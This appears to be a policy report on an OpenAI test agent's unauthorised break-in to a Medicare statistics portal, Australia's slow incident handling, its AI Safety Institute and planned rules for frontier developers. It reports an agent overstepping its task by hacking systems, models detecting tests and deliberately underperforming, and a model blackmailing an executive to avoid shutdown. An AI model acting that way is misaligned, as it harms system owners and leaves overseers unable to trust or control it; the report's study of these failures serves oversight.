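| Email until staff saw it | 2.42 am on 10 September to 2.12 pm on 11 September | 35½ hours |
| Staff saw it until they told ASD | to 5.26 pm on 15 September | 4 days |
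| ASD knew until the prime minister's office did | to 19 September | 4 days |
| Prime minister's office knew until the public did | to 24 September | 5 days |

OpenAI may have found the breach earlier than 12 August, since the documents show only that its security team had recorded it by then. In that case, the first stage was shorter and the second lasted more than 29 days.

The SOCI Act requires operators of critical infrastructure to report incidents within 12 or 72 hours of becoming aware of them. The email came 84 days after the breach and 29 days after OpenAI became aware of it, which is almost ten times the longer limit. A 72-hour rule would have required OpenAI to report by 15 August. The 12-hour limit wouldn't have applied even to an infrastructure operator, because the breach disrupted no essential service.

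OpenAI attributed the delay between discovering the breach and giving notice of it to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A company needs some time to avoid false alarms, but it can send a warning first and the details later. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, conceded this at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He apologised and said OpenAI had learned to inform people "even with partial information", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports. The company now promises to notify affected organisations immediately and update them regularly.

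### Why nobody noticed

Information Age reports that Kwon also agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent its email. Services Australia had missed it for 84 days, and there is no sign that the agency was about to find it.

OpenAI might not have found the Medicare breach if its agents had not also broken into Hugging Face in July. The attention that incident attracted led the company to search billions of old test and training runs for similar behaviour. A test that marks only the final answer can easily miss such behaviour, because an agent that breaks into a website may still produce the right figure. In the Straits Times article *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, said tests should examine how an agent reaches its goal as well as whether it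 gets there.

Information Age reports that, in the week before the hearing, OpenAI said it was reviewing about 50 petabytes of old records with some 7,000 AI chips, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. It had notified over 100 organisations worldwide of incidents. Anthropic said it had looked for unauthorised access to Australian government systems and found none. Nobody outside either company has published a check of these results.

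A reporting deadline that starts when a developer becomes aware of an incident gives the developer a reason not to look very hard, because one that never searches its records never has to report anything. The deadline will therefore achieve little unless developers must also monitor their agents.

Even a diligent developer can report only what its own agents do, and a criminal who runs an open-weight model on rented computers won't notify the victim. Government agencies therefore need their own detection, some of which is simple. For example, a server that only publishes statistics seldom needs new files, so an alert for any unexpected file might have caught the agent's test file that morning.

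### How Services Australia handled the email

OpenAI sent its notice to a public address for reporting security flaws. Services Australia has a security centre that operates 24 hours a day, but its staff checked this inbox only once a day, and on 10 September they missed the email. They saw it on Friday afternoon, began verifying the flaw on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday. They took the portal offline at 6 pm that day, 5 days and 15 hours after OpenAI sent the email.

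According to a national audit covered in IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*, the agency recorded 11,413 privacy incidents in 2024–25, or about 31 a day, and processed only 27% of confirmed data breaches within the required time between July 2019 and June 2025. Most of the incidents did not involve hacking, but the workload and past delays make the slow response to the portal breach less surprising.

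Services Australia could have switched the portal off on Friday and checked the flaw afterwards. The notice came from a well-known company, staff could have confirmed the sender's identity with a phone call, and few people would have missed a statistics website over a weekend. A general rule to disconnect first would be dangerous, because a prankster could then shut down government websites by email. A website that pays pensions needs more checking before anyone disconnects it. OpenAI could also have called ASD's 24-hour hotline instead of emailing a public inbox.

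Staff rated the incident "low" impact, which was reasonable for the data involved, but they did not consider the cause. A similar agent could have been inside another agency's systems, yet ASD learned of the breach only on the fifth day after the email, and the Australian AI Safety Institute on the ninth. A ministerial adviser asked whether anyone had contacted the Institute and suggested doing so on Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised". Incident forms could include a separate question about whether an AI agent was involved, so that staff alert specialists even when they rate the damage as low.

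### Telling the public

Albanese revealed the breach at a press conference in New York on 24 September, Australian time. Security teams usually delay publicity until they have fixed the vulnerability, because an announcement may help other attackers find it. That explains the delay until the portal went offline on 15 September, but not the further nine days before the announcement.

The emails suggest that officials also wanted to control the timing of disclosure. OpenAI had just disclosed six other incidents, and the minister's office worried that the company would publish this one too. Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, said he would ask OpenAI not to publish without "mutual agreement".

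The government had some reason to confirm the facts before announcing anything about Medicare. But other agencies with old statistics websites needed to hear about the breach sooner than the public did, and a confidential warning could have reached them by 16 September.

### Investigations without a prosecution

When Albanese announced the breach, he set up a taskforce to review the government's response and advise whether to refer the case to the police. ASD helped with the forensic work. Albanese said there would "obviously be legal consequences".

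OpenAI has so far faced no legal consequences. In November the Australian Federal Police said it had received no formal report of a crime, had not opened an investigation and saw no need for further action at that stage, according to Information Age. Some news reports said the agent had broken no current law, but the police statement doesn't establish that, because nobody had formally referred the case to them.

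A prosecution would have been difficult anyway. Australia's main hacking offences apply only to a person who intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. OpenAI's staff had asked for research on medical spending, and an AI agent is not a person a court can convict. The government is now considering new offences for companies in this position.

The parliamentary committee on AI wrote to Albanese on 12 October with early advice, including an immediate review of the protections on all government data stores, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported that the government was then accused of vetting the letter.

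### The Rapid Review

The taskforce's work became the Rapid Review, a cross-agency study led by Albanese's department. On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. The table matches the main recommendations relevant to this case with what went wrong, using Piper Alderman's summary and HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

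| What went wrong | Recommendation | Would it have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI took 29 days to report | Consider compulsory reporting within a fixed time | Yes, if the deadline is a few days or less |
| Services Australia took four days to tell ASD | Clarify when agencies must report and escalate | Probably, if someone also reads the inbox at weekends |
| An old website gave the agent a way in | Shut down or isolate systems that needn't be online | Only in part, since the public had to be able to reach the statistics |
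| Nobody in government saw the breach | Improve security practices, incident response and AI literacy | Unclear without knowing why the agency missed it |

Several recommendations are only to "consider" or "explore" something, so accepting them commits the government to very little. The government has also withheld the full report, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Marles said the report shows that Australia has "really good cybersecurity protections". That claim is hard to reconcile with a break-in that went unnoticed for 84 days, and outsiders can't check it. The government could publish an account of why the monitoring failed without describing any flaw that hasn't been fixed.

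Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, asked Services Australia to move the portal's data to data.gov.au, the government's newer and better-protected site for public statistics. This straightforward repair removes one old system, but the agency still has to find the others.

### The websites that went down in October

A second test came before the review had finished. In August the security company Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that helps run about 70% of the world's websites. PHP's developers kept the flaws secret while they prepared a fix, but details leaked on 20 October, a day before its planned release, according to Khaleej Times' *Websites go dark as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026).

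The internet company Cloudflare counted thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the ten hours before the announcement and hundreds of thousands in the two hours after it, according to The Journal's *Websites around the world go dark after critical security flaws exposed*. These figures don't measure successful break-ins.

Australian agencies moved much faster than Services Australia had in September. ASD issued a critical alert on the evening of 21 October, and some government websites went offline overnight for repairs. The Bureau of Statistics and Jobs and Skills Australia were back online soon after Thursday morning, according to Information Age's *Govt sites go down after AI finds 'critical' PHP vulnerabilities* (2026). At the time of its alert, ASD knew of no attacks using the PHP flaws.

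This was the easier case, because people worldwide were discussing the problem and a fix was ready. Even so, the outages affected ASD's own website, cyber.gov.au, where other organisations go for its advice. ASD could post its alert on social media, but an operator under attack shouldn't have to look there for instructions.

Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs and cyber security, said AI had cut the usual time between a flaw's discovery and its first use by attackers from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. He gave no source in the reported remarks, and such averages depend heavily on which flaws are counted, but the PHP case is consistent with the 10-hour figure. The Medicare portal stayed online for about 135 hours after OpenAI's email, which would have given an attacker plenty of time if the email had leaked.

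### Protecting companies that report

A company that reports its own mistake gives the authorities evidence against itself. Limited-use protection is meant to make reporting safer by restricting what the government may do with the information.

Australia already gives some legal protection to companies that report cyber attacks against them, under the Cyber Security Act 2024 and the Intelligence Services Act 2001. If a company tells the Australian Signals Directorate or the National Cyber Security Coordinator about an attack, government bodies generally can't use what it disclosed against it in civil or regulatory action. Regulators can still get the same facts through their own powers, and the police and intelligence agencies keep their usual functions, as Mondaq's *Voluntary Cyber Incident Disclosure* explains.

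Extending the protection to developers would cover companies such as OpenAI, whose product carried out the June break-in, and that is much harder to defend than protecting victims. The Rapid Review recommended exploring this extension for incident and vulnerability reports, and the parliamentary committee's final report would extend the protection to information that companies must give certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity. According to Piper Alderman, regulators could still investigate independently and impose penalties.

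The main objection to the committee's rule is that it would shield a careless company. If the rule had been in force in September, a regulator could not have used OpenAI's email to justify a fine. It could have asked Services Australia for the portal's logs and, if its powers allowed, OpenAI for its test records, but without the email it would not have known to ask. If the law also stopped a regulator from using a report to decide what to investigate, the company would be close to immune.

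When only the company knows about an incident, its lawyers may advise it to say as little as possible, and the government loses the details it needs to warn others. This is a strong reason to protect voluntary reports of near misses. The reason is weaker for reports that the law already requires, although a company can comply and still leave out most of what matters.

One compromise comes from American aviation, where the regulator generally waives the penalty for a pilot who reports an accidental rule breach within 10 days, but not for deliberate or criminal conduct. A similar deadline would have left OpenAI without protection, since it took at least 29 days to report. Australia could also prevent a company's report from being used as evidence against it, while still using other evidence to penalise a company that ignored obvious warnings.

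### Preparing for a "vulnerability storm"

The Department of Home Affairs has told federal agencies to prepare for a "vulnerability storm", in which AI lets attackers exploit known flaws, old systems and poor security habits faster and more cheaply. The department says agencies don't need the most advanced AI models to protect themselves. It tells them to follow the existing rules, including ASD's Essential Eight, a set of basic controls such as patching, backups and restricted administrator access. It also wants a senior executive to be accountable for the risk. According to Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks*, ASD says in an annex that attackers now need hours rather than days to exploit a flaw, and tells agencies to replace or isolate old technology.

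The advice fits the Medicare breach well, because the portal was an old system of this kind, but it fits the PHP flaws less well. Those flaws had been present for more than a decade, and even an agency that patched everything on time would have been exposed until the fix came out. Basic controls can limit what an intruder does after getting in, but somebody has to find such flaws first, and Burke has said the government should use AI to do that. Both tasks need staff, so an agency with a hundred old systems and a small security team will have to choose which to fix, and should start with those that are online and connected to personal records or payments.

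### Who could order a disconnection

In a worse case, an agent could get into the system that pays pensions and still be running when someone notices. Who could stop it would depend on what had to be disconnected.

| What to disconnect | Who could do it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A federal agency's own system | The agency's executives | Payments stop too |
| An AI product used across federal agencies | Home Affairs, by a direction like the one that banned DeepSeek in 2025 | Agencies may not know which software contains it |
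| A private power or water system | The operator, or the government under the SOCI Act | Intervention is a last resort and takes time |
| An agent running on a developer's computers abroad | The developer | Australia may only be able to ask |

The last row is the weakest point. On 17 September, ASD helped schedule a call with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco for five days later. Services Australia spoke to the company sooner, and nobody was in a hurry because the test had ended in June. If an agent were still running, five days would be far too long. A direct number for someone who can stop the agent at any hour would be more useful than a prompt written report.

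Blocking the agent's internet traffic is another option. The government plans to work with telecommunications and cloud companies to enable them to block threats before they reach their targets, according to Tony Burke's *SECURING OUR FUTURE*. But many customers can share one internet address at a cloud provider, so blocking that address may also cut off unrelated customers. In 2013 Australia's corporate regulator tried to block a fraudulent website by its internet address and accidentally cut off more than a thousand others.

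The Department of Industry, Science and Resources says the government's AI plan relies on the Australian Government Crisis Management Framework in a national emergency. The framework gives each kind of crisis a lead minister and a coordinating agency. An attack on pension payments would be a cyber incident, a failure of government services and a dispute with an American company, so ministers need to agree beforehand who leads. The framework also depends on someone reporting the incident. In September the National Cyber Security Coordinator, who coordinates the response to major cyber incidents, learned of the Medicare breach nine days after OpenAI's email.

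The government has not said publicly whether it has rehearsed a case like this. APRA's planned stress test in 2027 will include AI-driven disruption, but it covers financial firms, not Services Australia. A realistic exercise could start with another email to the public inbox at 2.42 am, this time on a Saturday. The agent would be inside the payments system and still running, and the developer's security team would not answer. The organisers could time how long it took someone to read the email, tell ASD and cut the agent off. They should also test whether Services Australia could pay pensioners on Monday with the system switched off.

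## Building the capacity to evaluate models with a small workforce

Australia could handle a runaway AI agent better if it knew beforehand what the agent could do. Evaluation means giving an AI model tasks, recording what it does, and using the results to judge how dangerous it could be. This is mainly the job of the Australian AI Safety Institute (AISI), which opened in 2026 with a small budget and no legal powers.

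### What an evaluation needs

Suppose testers want to know whether a new model could break into a hospital's network. They build a simulated hospital, give the model the tools a hacker would use, and run it perhaps a hundred times. They need five things:

- Access before release, while the developer can still change the model or hold it back. Testers also need a version without the usual safeguards, because a determined attacker may get around them.
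- Skilled testers. Someone who can't hack may not be able to tell whether the model failed because it lacked the ability or because the instructions were poor.
- Compute. A developer can run a closed model for the testers, but they have to run an open-weight model themselves.
- Security clearances, so that intelligence agencies can tell the testers what real attackers are trying.
- Someone with the power to act on the result.

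Australia lacked the first of these in April 2026, when Britain could test Anthropic's Mythos but Australia could not. In Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, the independent MP Kate Chaney attributed Britain's early access to its institute's funding, which she put at 16 times AISI's. The funding probably helped, but the UK institute, which dates from 2023, has also had longer to win developers' trust. Merchant notes that Britain has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whereas Australia's first was with Anthropic.

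Even the UK institute has no right to test a model. It depends on developers' voluntary cooperation, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. So a larger budget would improve Australia's chances of early access but wouldn't guarantee it.

### From a promise in Seoul to a branch in Canberra

Australia signed the Seoul Declaration on AI safety in May 2024. Almost a year later, it was the only signatory that had not met its commitment to create an AI safety institute, according to The Strategist's *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* (2025). The government announced the Australian AI Safety Institute (AISI) on 25 November 2025.

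The government first presented it as partly a watchdog that would help ensure AI companies obeyed Australian law, as iTnews' *Labor bets on agency to monitor AI companies* reported. By February the industry department was telling ministers that AISI was not a compliance or enforcement body, had no statutory powers and would not advise the public. These briefs, released under freedom of information law as the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), describe a branch of the department with four teams:

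- The Emerging AI Risks team watches for new capabilities and harms.
- The Technical AI Safety Evaluation team tests models.
- The AI Risk Advisory team advises agencies and deals with outside experts and the intelligence community.
- The AI Regulatory Engagement team handles requests from regulators and tracks whether they act on known risks.

Kate Conroy heads the institute. She is a philosopher and air force reservist who previously led the Royal Australian Air Force's work on AI. Paul Salmon leads its safety science research, and other staff have worked at the UK institute and Google DeepMind.

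The Department of Industry, Science and Resources planned to begin in-house testing of frontier models by 30 April 2026. On 25 May, its *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) still described AISI as "currently being established". In July, assistant technology minister Charlton said AISI had started testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month of operation. He did not name the models or give any results, so outsiders can't yet judge how good the tests are.

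AISI can give its findings to regulators, and the National AI Centre passes advice on to businesses. Under the plan the government announced on 10 November, a new regulator would enforce the rules for frontier developers and AISI would supply the technical expertise. A British parliamentary committee wants a similar division, in which ministers decide how much risk to accept, the institute supplies evidence and a separate regulator enforces the limits. When testing is separate from enforcement, a developer may share more with the testers because they can't fine it. But if the testers and the regulator don't communicate, a worrying result may not lead to any action.

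### Risks among interacting agents

AISI's first publication was a study it commissioned from the Gradient Institute on the risks that arise when AI agents interact. Testing one model at a time can miss these risks, and testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, because the number of possible pairs rises from 45 with ten agents to 4,950 with a hundred.

The study sorts deployments into three tiers, according to GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026). The examples in this table are invented.

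| Tier | Example | Who could control the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | A hospital's booking agent deals with its own rostering agent | The hospital can change or stop both |
| Federated governance | The hospital's agent orders from a supplier's agent under agreed rules | Each side controls its own agent, and the contract can set rules for both |
| Open environment | The hospital's agent deals with an unknown agent on the internet | The hospital can restrict only its own agent |

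The study's main finding is that some risks fall outside any single organisation's control. For each risk, it identifies who may be able to apply a control and where nobody currently can. Charlton compared the problem to traffic, where drivers can all obey the rules and still cause gridlock. Deliberate attacks can also spread between agents if one accepts a malicious instruction and passes it on.

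The study provides a framework for thinking about these failures but doesn't measure how often they happen. It still helps an assessor by showing where advice to individual companies won't be enough. For example, a hospital can limit how much its agent may spend, but it can't find out who runs the agent it is dealing with until somebody sets up a way of identifying agents.

AISI's other early project, which CSIRO leads with help from British partners, concerns alignment, or whether an AI system does what people intend. It studies how humans can check the work of capable AI systems at scale. For example, if agents write more software in a day than a team can read in a year, people will need a reliable way to decide which parts to inspect. In July, Charlton expected results later in the year.

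### What the budget buys

The department received A$29.8 million for AISI over four years. Only A$3.5 million of that was for the first financial year, according to Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget*. That leaves about A$8.8 million a year for the next three, before funding drops to A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30.

The table uses Merchant's figures for Australia, Britain and Canada. The Singapore figure comes from Weatherall's *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI* (2026). Populations other than Australia's are approximate.

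| Country | Annual budget | Population | Budget per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | A$7.5 million | 27.9 million | A$0.27 |
| United Kingdom | A$132 million (£66 million) | 69.5 million | A$1.90 |
| Canada | A$11 million | 41.5 million | A$0.27 |
| Singapore | A$11 million | 6.1 million | A$1.80 |

Britain spends nearly 18 times as much as Australia in total and seven times as much per person. Spending per person shows each country's relative effort, and on that measure Australia matches Canada. Total spending is a better guide to what an institute can do, because testing a model costs about the same whether a country has 28 million people or 70 million.

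The department's briefs don't give a headcount, but the budget limits it. If each employee cost A$250,000 a year, including office and computer systems, A$7.5 million would pay for 30 people and nothing else. If a third of the money went on compute and outside research, the rest would pay for 20. Only one of the four teams does hands-on testing, and an equal split would give it five to eight people. The UK institute has more than 100 technical staff, according to EIN Presswire's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government’s AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025).

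Tim Ayres, the minister for industry and innovation, told a Senate hearing that AISI would "get stronger and better over time". Others want a much larger budget now. Chaney proposed up to A$100 million a year. According to Failure First, a website on AI safety, 77% of the 139 AI safety professionals surveyed by Good Ancestors wanted at least A$25 million a year, though some of them may hope to work at AISI.

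The parliamentary committee on AI also recommended more money for AISI in its final report, which Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* covered on 24 November. The government doesn't appear to have granted any by early December, even though its plan for a regulator would give AISI more to do.

### A small pool of testers

More money wouldn't produce experienced testers immediately. People who can evaluate a frontier model could also work for the company that made it, which has far more to spend. By Weatherall's figure, OpenAI spent US$19 billion on research and development in 2025, equivalent to AISI's annual budget every two to three hours.

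Government hiring adds further obstacles. The department expected recruitment to take several months. Australia normally gives security clearances only to its own citizens, so many foreign researchers at Australian universities cannot do classified work. When the government announced AISI, Michael Noetel of the University of Queensland argued that its leader would need credibility in Silicon Valley to attract staff and negotiate access.

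A small team can also lose all its expertise in a field when one person resigns. Suppose AISI had one specialist in each of five fields, and each had a 20% chance of leaving in a year. The chance of losing its only expert in at least one field that year would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. With three specialists in each field, the chance of losing everyone in at least one field would be about 4%.

Borrowed staff can fill some of these gaps. The agreement Australia signed with Britain in May allows for staff exchanges, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. An Australian who spent a year in London would learn methods that AISI could otherwise take years to develop. But a team of six would lose a third of its staff while two people were away, so Australia would gain more at first by hosting British testers, if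 Britain could spare them.

Australia already borrows experts from universities and companies. Before AISI existed, Australia joined an international test of how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The government used researchers from CSIRO's Data61, the Gradient Institute, the University of New South Wales and two private firms, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Singapore, Japan and Britain led the exercise, so Australia contributed without designing and running the whole test.

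That exercise was a project of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the network of AI safety institutes. The network has ten government members, including Australia. Australia's AI Safety Institute says other joint exercises have tested agents for data leaks, fraud and cyber threats. Sharing the work lets each country specialise, but the members choose the questions together and may leave out a danger specific to Australia.

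University researchers also need computing power. The Australian Academy of Science's *Australia must leverage the benefits of the AI boom* warns that the main federal programme for research infrastructure has no certain funding after 2028. It proposes a 2.5% levy on the revenue of AI and data centre companies to pay for public computing. A cheaper first step would be to reserve a small amount of existing capacity for testing open-weight models, which Australian researchers can study without a developer's permission.

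### National security or the public interest?

The United States Studies Centre report by Merchant recommends limiting AISI to national security testing within Five Eyes. Merchant argues that general testing is no longer scarce, because the network has ten members and private firms also sell it. Classified testing is scarcer. The US government wants to know whether models could help with cyber attacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and Australia is one of the few countries it trusts. Australia's signals directorate is also already building similar cyber skills under REDSPICE.

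On this view, AISI would bring the Five Eyes institutes together to test models from rival countries and combine the results with intelligence about how those countries might use them. Merchant thinks this would also make Australia more valuable to Washington, which would help Australia bargain for access to frontier AI.

The bargaining benefit is uncertain. The United States has its own testing centre, Britain offers far more staff, and Merchant accepts that Washington could do the work itself or that another partner could do it first. The argument about scarce resources is stronger, and it still applies if Washington offers nothing in return.

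The first argument for broader work is that AI causes everyday harms, including through apps that make fake nude images and chatbots that have isolated teenagers. Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, wants a wider set of measures against these harms, and reports that Conroy plans to work on both them and frontier risks. Unions want AISI to help hold developers to Australian law, according to techpartner.news' *AI Safety Institute to ensure AI company compliance*. Secrecy is another reason for caution about a narrow mandate, because classified findings can't be used to warn schools or small businesses.

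Alexander Saeri, an AI governance researcher at the University of Queensland, agrees that these everyday problems need attention but argues that AISI must focus on risks of severe or catastrophic harm. Other parts of government already deal with consumer safety and discrimination. They may not have anyone who can test a model, though, and AISI could help them without taking over their responsibilities.

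AISI has few testers, so it should choose projects that nobody else is likely to do. Britain will probably test new American models for biological danger anyway, so repeating all of that work would add little. British testers are unlikely to check whether an agent can trick Medicare's claims system, or whether a chatbot misstates Australian welfare rules. AISI and ASD could also test models against copies of software that only Australian banks or power companies use. These projects would mix national security with consumer protection, but they would make the best use of Australia's few testers.

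### How a test can mislead

Weatherall mentions experiments in which AI systems detected that they were being tested and deliberately underperformed. Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 10% of real tasks, but recognises nine out of ten tests and avoids the shortcut in those. The testers would see the shortcut in only 1% of runs and could approve a model that takes it ten times as often in real use.

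More realistic tests make it harder for a model to detect that it is being tested. Testers can use ordinary files and messages instead of an obviously invented company, then compare the results with records of real use. If the model behaves better in tests than in real use, they should distrust the tests.

A small number of runs can also make a model look safer than it is. If a model does nothing wrong in 100 runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3% at the usual 95% confidence level, which would mean 30,000 failures in a million tasks.

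Tests can also exaggerate the danger. Charlton described a test in which a model acted as an email agent for a fictional company and learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model used blackmail in 96% of trials. The researchers had built the scenario to provoke bad behaviour, so the result shows that the model could blackmail someone, not that most office assistants would.

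### Evaluators inside the laboratories

The parliamentary committee wants evaluators to work inside frontier laboratories with "employee-like access" to their systems and activities, according to Piper Alderman. The evaluators would have to report any risks and incidents they found to the government, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, which cites the committee's October letter.

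An evaluator embedded in an AI company could read training records, see the company's own results and ask engineers why a safeguard had failed, while an outside tester sees only what a model does during the test. In the Medicare case, an evaluator with access to OpenAI's security records could have warned the Australian government about a month before the company did, but might not have found the breach any earlier than OpenAI's own staff.

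Evaluators who work in a company's office for years may start to see its problems the way its staff do, or hope for a job there. Governments can reduce these risks by paying evaluators directly, rotating them and making them wait before joining the company. Developers will also worry about trade secrets, particularly if an evaluator moves from one laboratory to a competitor.

Australia's main difficulty is a shortage of staff. Placing two evaluators each at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would take six people, or between a fifth and a third of an institute of 20 to 30. Australia could more easily place one or two people in a team that Britain or another partner already had inside a company.

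### Relying on foreign results

To work around the shortage, the committee suggests letting laboratories that train their models offshore, which currently include all the frontier developers, meet the same requirements through the network of institutes and related organisations. Australia's medicines regulator already uses assessments by trusted overseas regulators in a similar way. But a developer can update a model overnight, whereas a medicine keeps the same formula after approval. Australia would need to know which version the foreign institute tested, whether the safeguards were on, and how many attempts the model had.

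Relying on the UK institute could also leave Australia without results it needs. If a developer refused to let the institute test a model, there would be no British result to use. Under their agreement, the two countries only "aim" to share information, and the British government might withhold a result it considered secret.

AISI could check foreign results without repeating every test. In the UK institute's tests of simulated supply-chain attacks, the attack rates were 29.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose a foreign report gave a rate of 6.3% for a model whose true rate was 29.2%. In 30 runs, AISI would expect about nine attacks at the true rate and two at the reported rate. If it questioned the report whenever it saw five or more attacks, it would miss the error about 4% of the time, and would wrongly question an accurate report of 6.3% about equally often.

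Even a small team could manage 30 runs to check the most important results. It should build its own simulation, because a model that recognised the original test could recognise it again.

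## Writing rules that bind AI developers based abroad

AISI can test only models that developers agree to show it, because no Australian law obliges them to cooperate. The government plans to change that in 2027. The new rules will have to work on companies whose staff, computers and model weights are almost all in the United States, and which could stop serving Australia if they disliked the terms.

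### From guardrails to a regulator

In September 2024 the industry department proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings such as hiring and health care. The guardrails included testing, human oversight and a way for people to challenge a decision. The department set out three options for making them law: amend existing laws one by one, pass a framework law to coordinate those amendments, or pass a single AI Act for the whole economy.

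A Senate committee chose the single Act that November. It also wanted general-purpose models included in the list of high-risk uses, according to ArtsHub's *Beacon of hope as Senate releases final report to stop AI theft*. Senators from the Coalition, the conservative opposition, disagreed. In *Dissenting report*, McGrath and Reynolds argued that safeguards shouldn't infringe on the opportunities AI offers.

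A law about high-risk uses is hard to apply to general-purpose models. A hiring tool has one known use, but the same chatbot can sort job applications and write malware. In February 2025, the government was still working out what counted as high risk, according to Mondaq's *Latest developments in AI, cyber security and digital platforms regulations*.

The government then turned away from a new law on economic grounds. The Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* estimated that AI would probably raise labour productivity by about 4.3% over a decade, and advised writing technology-specific rules only as a last resort. A separate government review concluded that consumer law was broadly fit for AI products, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *AI and the Australian Consumer Law*.

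The National AI Plan of December 2025 dropped the guardrails and relied on existing law. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reports that experts disagreed about this approach. Niloufer Selvadurai of Macquarie Law School welcomed looking for gaps in the law before filling them. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney compared the approach to regulating drones with road rules, because AI agents take actions as well as generate text. Her objection looks stronger now that an OpenAI agent has broken into the Medicare statistics portal, because Australia's hacking offences assume a human offender.

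On 15 July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised mandatory AI Standards, a move that Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) calls a course correction. He put the new Office of AI, which coordinates the drafting, in his own department rather than the industry department. *AI in Australia's interests*, by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, explains that the Standards build on the government's expectations for data centres. Those expectations, published in March, were guidance rather than binding law, according to Clayton Utz's *From patchwork to playbook*.

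Albanese attributes the July decision to AI companies' need for "social licence", or public acceptance. He said in November that the US midterm elections had confirmed this need, Information Age reports. The Medicare breach can't explain the decision, because the government didn't learn of it until September, but it probably did more to shape the safety rules. ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026) reports that by early October the government wanted developers to report rogue agents to both the affected organisation and ASD.

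On 10 November the government announced a regulator for frontier developers, but the government still relies on broader laws for everyday harms. Gadens' *Government announces AI consumer safety priorities* says new duties may arise under consumer, online safety and privacy law, so an Australian shop with a chatbot will probably deal with its existing regulators.

The timetable has slipped: in October the government still hoped to introduce a bill by the end of the year, but in November it promised further details by then and a bill in 2027. The politics look favourable, at least for a narrow safety law. The opposition proposed the parliamentary committee on AI (Hastie, Duniam and Violi 2026, *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*), and a Liberal senator co-signed the committee's early advice. That support matters because Labor has no majority in the Senate.

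### The six obligations and the gaps in them

The government released *Strengthening Australia against AI-driven cyber incidents* without draft legislation. The table shows the six proposed obligations listed by Piper Alderman, each with a question that the drafters still have to answer.

| A frontier developer would have to | Question for the drafters |
|---|---|
| Keep security controls through development and deployment | Does this cover tests run abroad on unreleased models? |
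| Identify and manage serious risks | How likely or harmful must a risk be? |
| Allow independent evaluation of its models | How much can evaluators see, and who protects trade secrets? |
| Notify the government of incidents rapidly | What is an incident, and how many hours is "rapidly"? |
| Maintain and publish a safety and security framework | What may the company leave out? |
| Respond to updated standards and rules | How much notice will it get? |

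The start date is also undecided, as are the size of the "significant penalties" and whether they will apply to directors personally.

The rules would cover frontier companies that "wish to operate in Australia", but the government hasn't said whether it will identify those companies by training compute, capability, revenue or something else. The duties need to cover everything a company runs, including its tests. In the Medicare case, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model in the United States, so a law that covered only products on sale in Australia would not have applied.

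Even then, the law might not cover a developer that has no Australian customers but whose AI agents could still reach Australian computers. Parliament could close this gap by basing the reporting duty on where the damage happens, although it would have little power over a company that ignored the duty.

The definition of an incident could easily be too broad. According to Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, it would include "misaligned behavior" that conflicts with the developer's intentions. If a developer ran a billion tests a year and an agent disobeyed an instruction in one of every 10,000, the regulator would receive 100,000 reports, most of them about trivial acts. A better definition would cover an agent that gains unauthorised access to someone else's system or escapes the limits its developer set. The first criterion would have covered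 the Medicare breach, and the second would also catch some near misses.

### What the parliamentary committee wants

All six obligations match advice in the committee's letter of 12 October. Its final report, *Artificial Intelligence – the Australian way*, followed in November with 46 recommendations. Besides the safety rules for developers, it recommends a standing parliamentary committee on AI and clearer responsibility when an AI agent does work that a person or company would otherwise do. It also recommends that the government consider how chatbots that give legal, financial or mental health advice fit alongside the regulated professions, Piper Alderman reports.

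The committee split over copyright. The majority wants a system, backed by strong penalties, for paying Australian creators when a company trains a model in Australia on their work. It does not expressly recommend that companies get permission first. Senator Pocock's dissent would make companies responsible for seeking permission and leave copyright law unchanged for three years while creators enforce their existing rights. Anthropic has asked for an opt-out system, in which it could use a work unless the owner objected.

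These proposals show the limits of a rule tied to location. The committee noted that companies already train models overseas on Australian work without paying for it. If Australia charges only for training done in Australia, a company can avoid the charge by training in Texas. Dropping the charge would attract more data centres, but creators would lose their main bargaining power at home.

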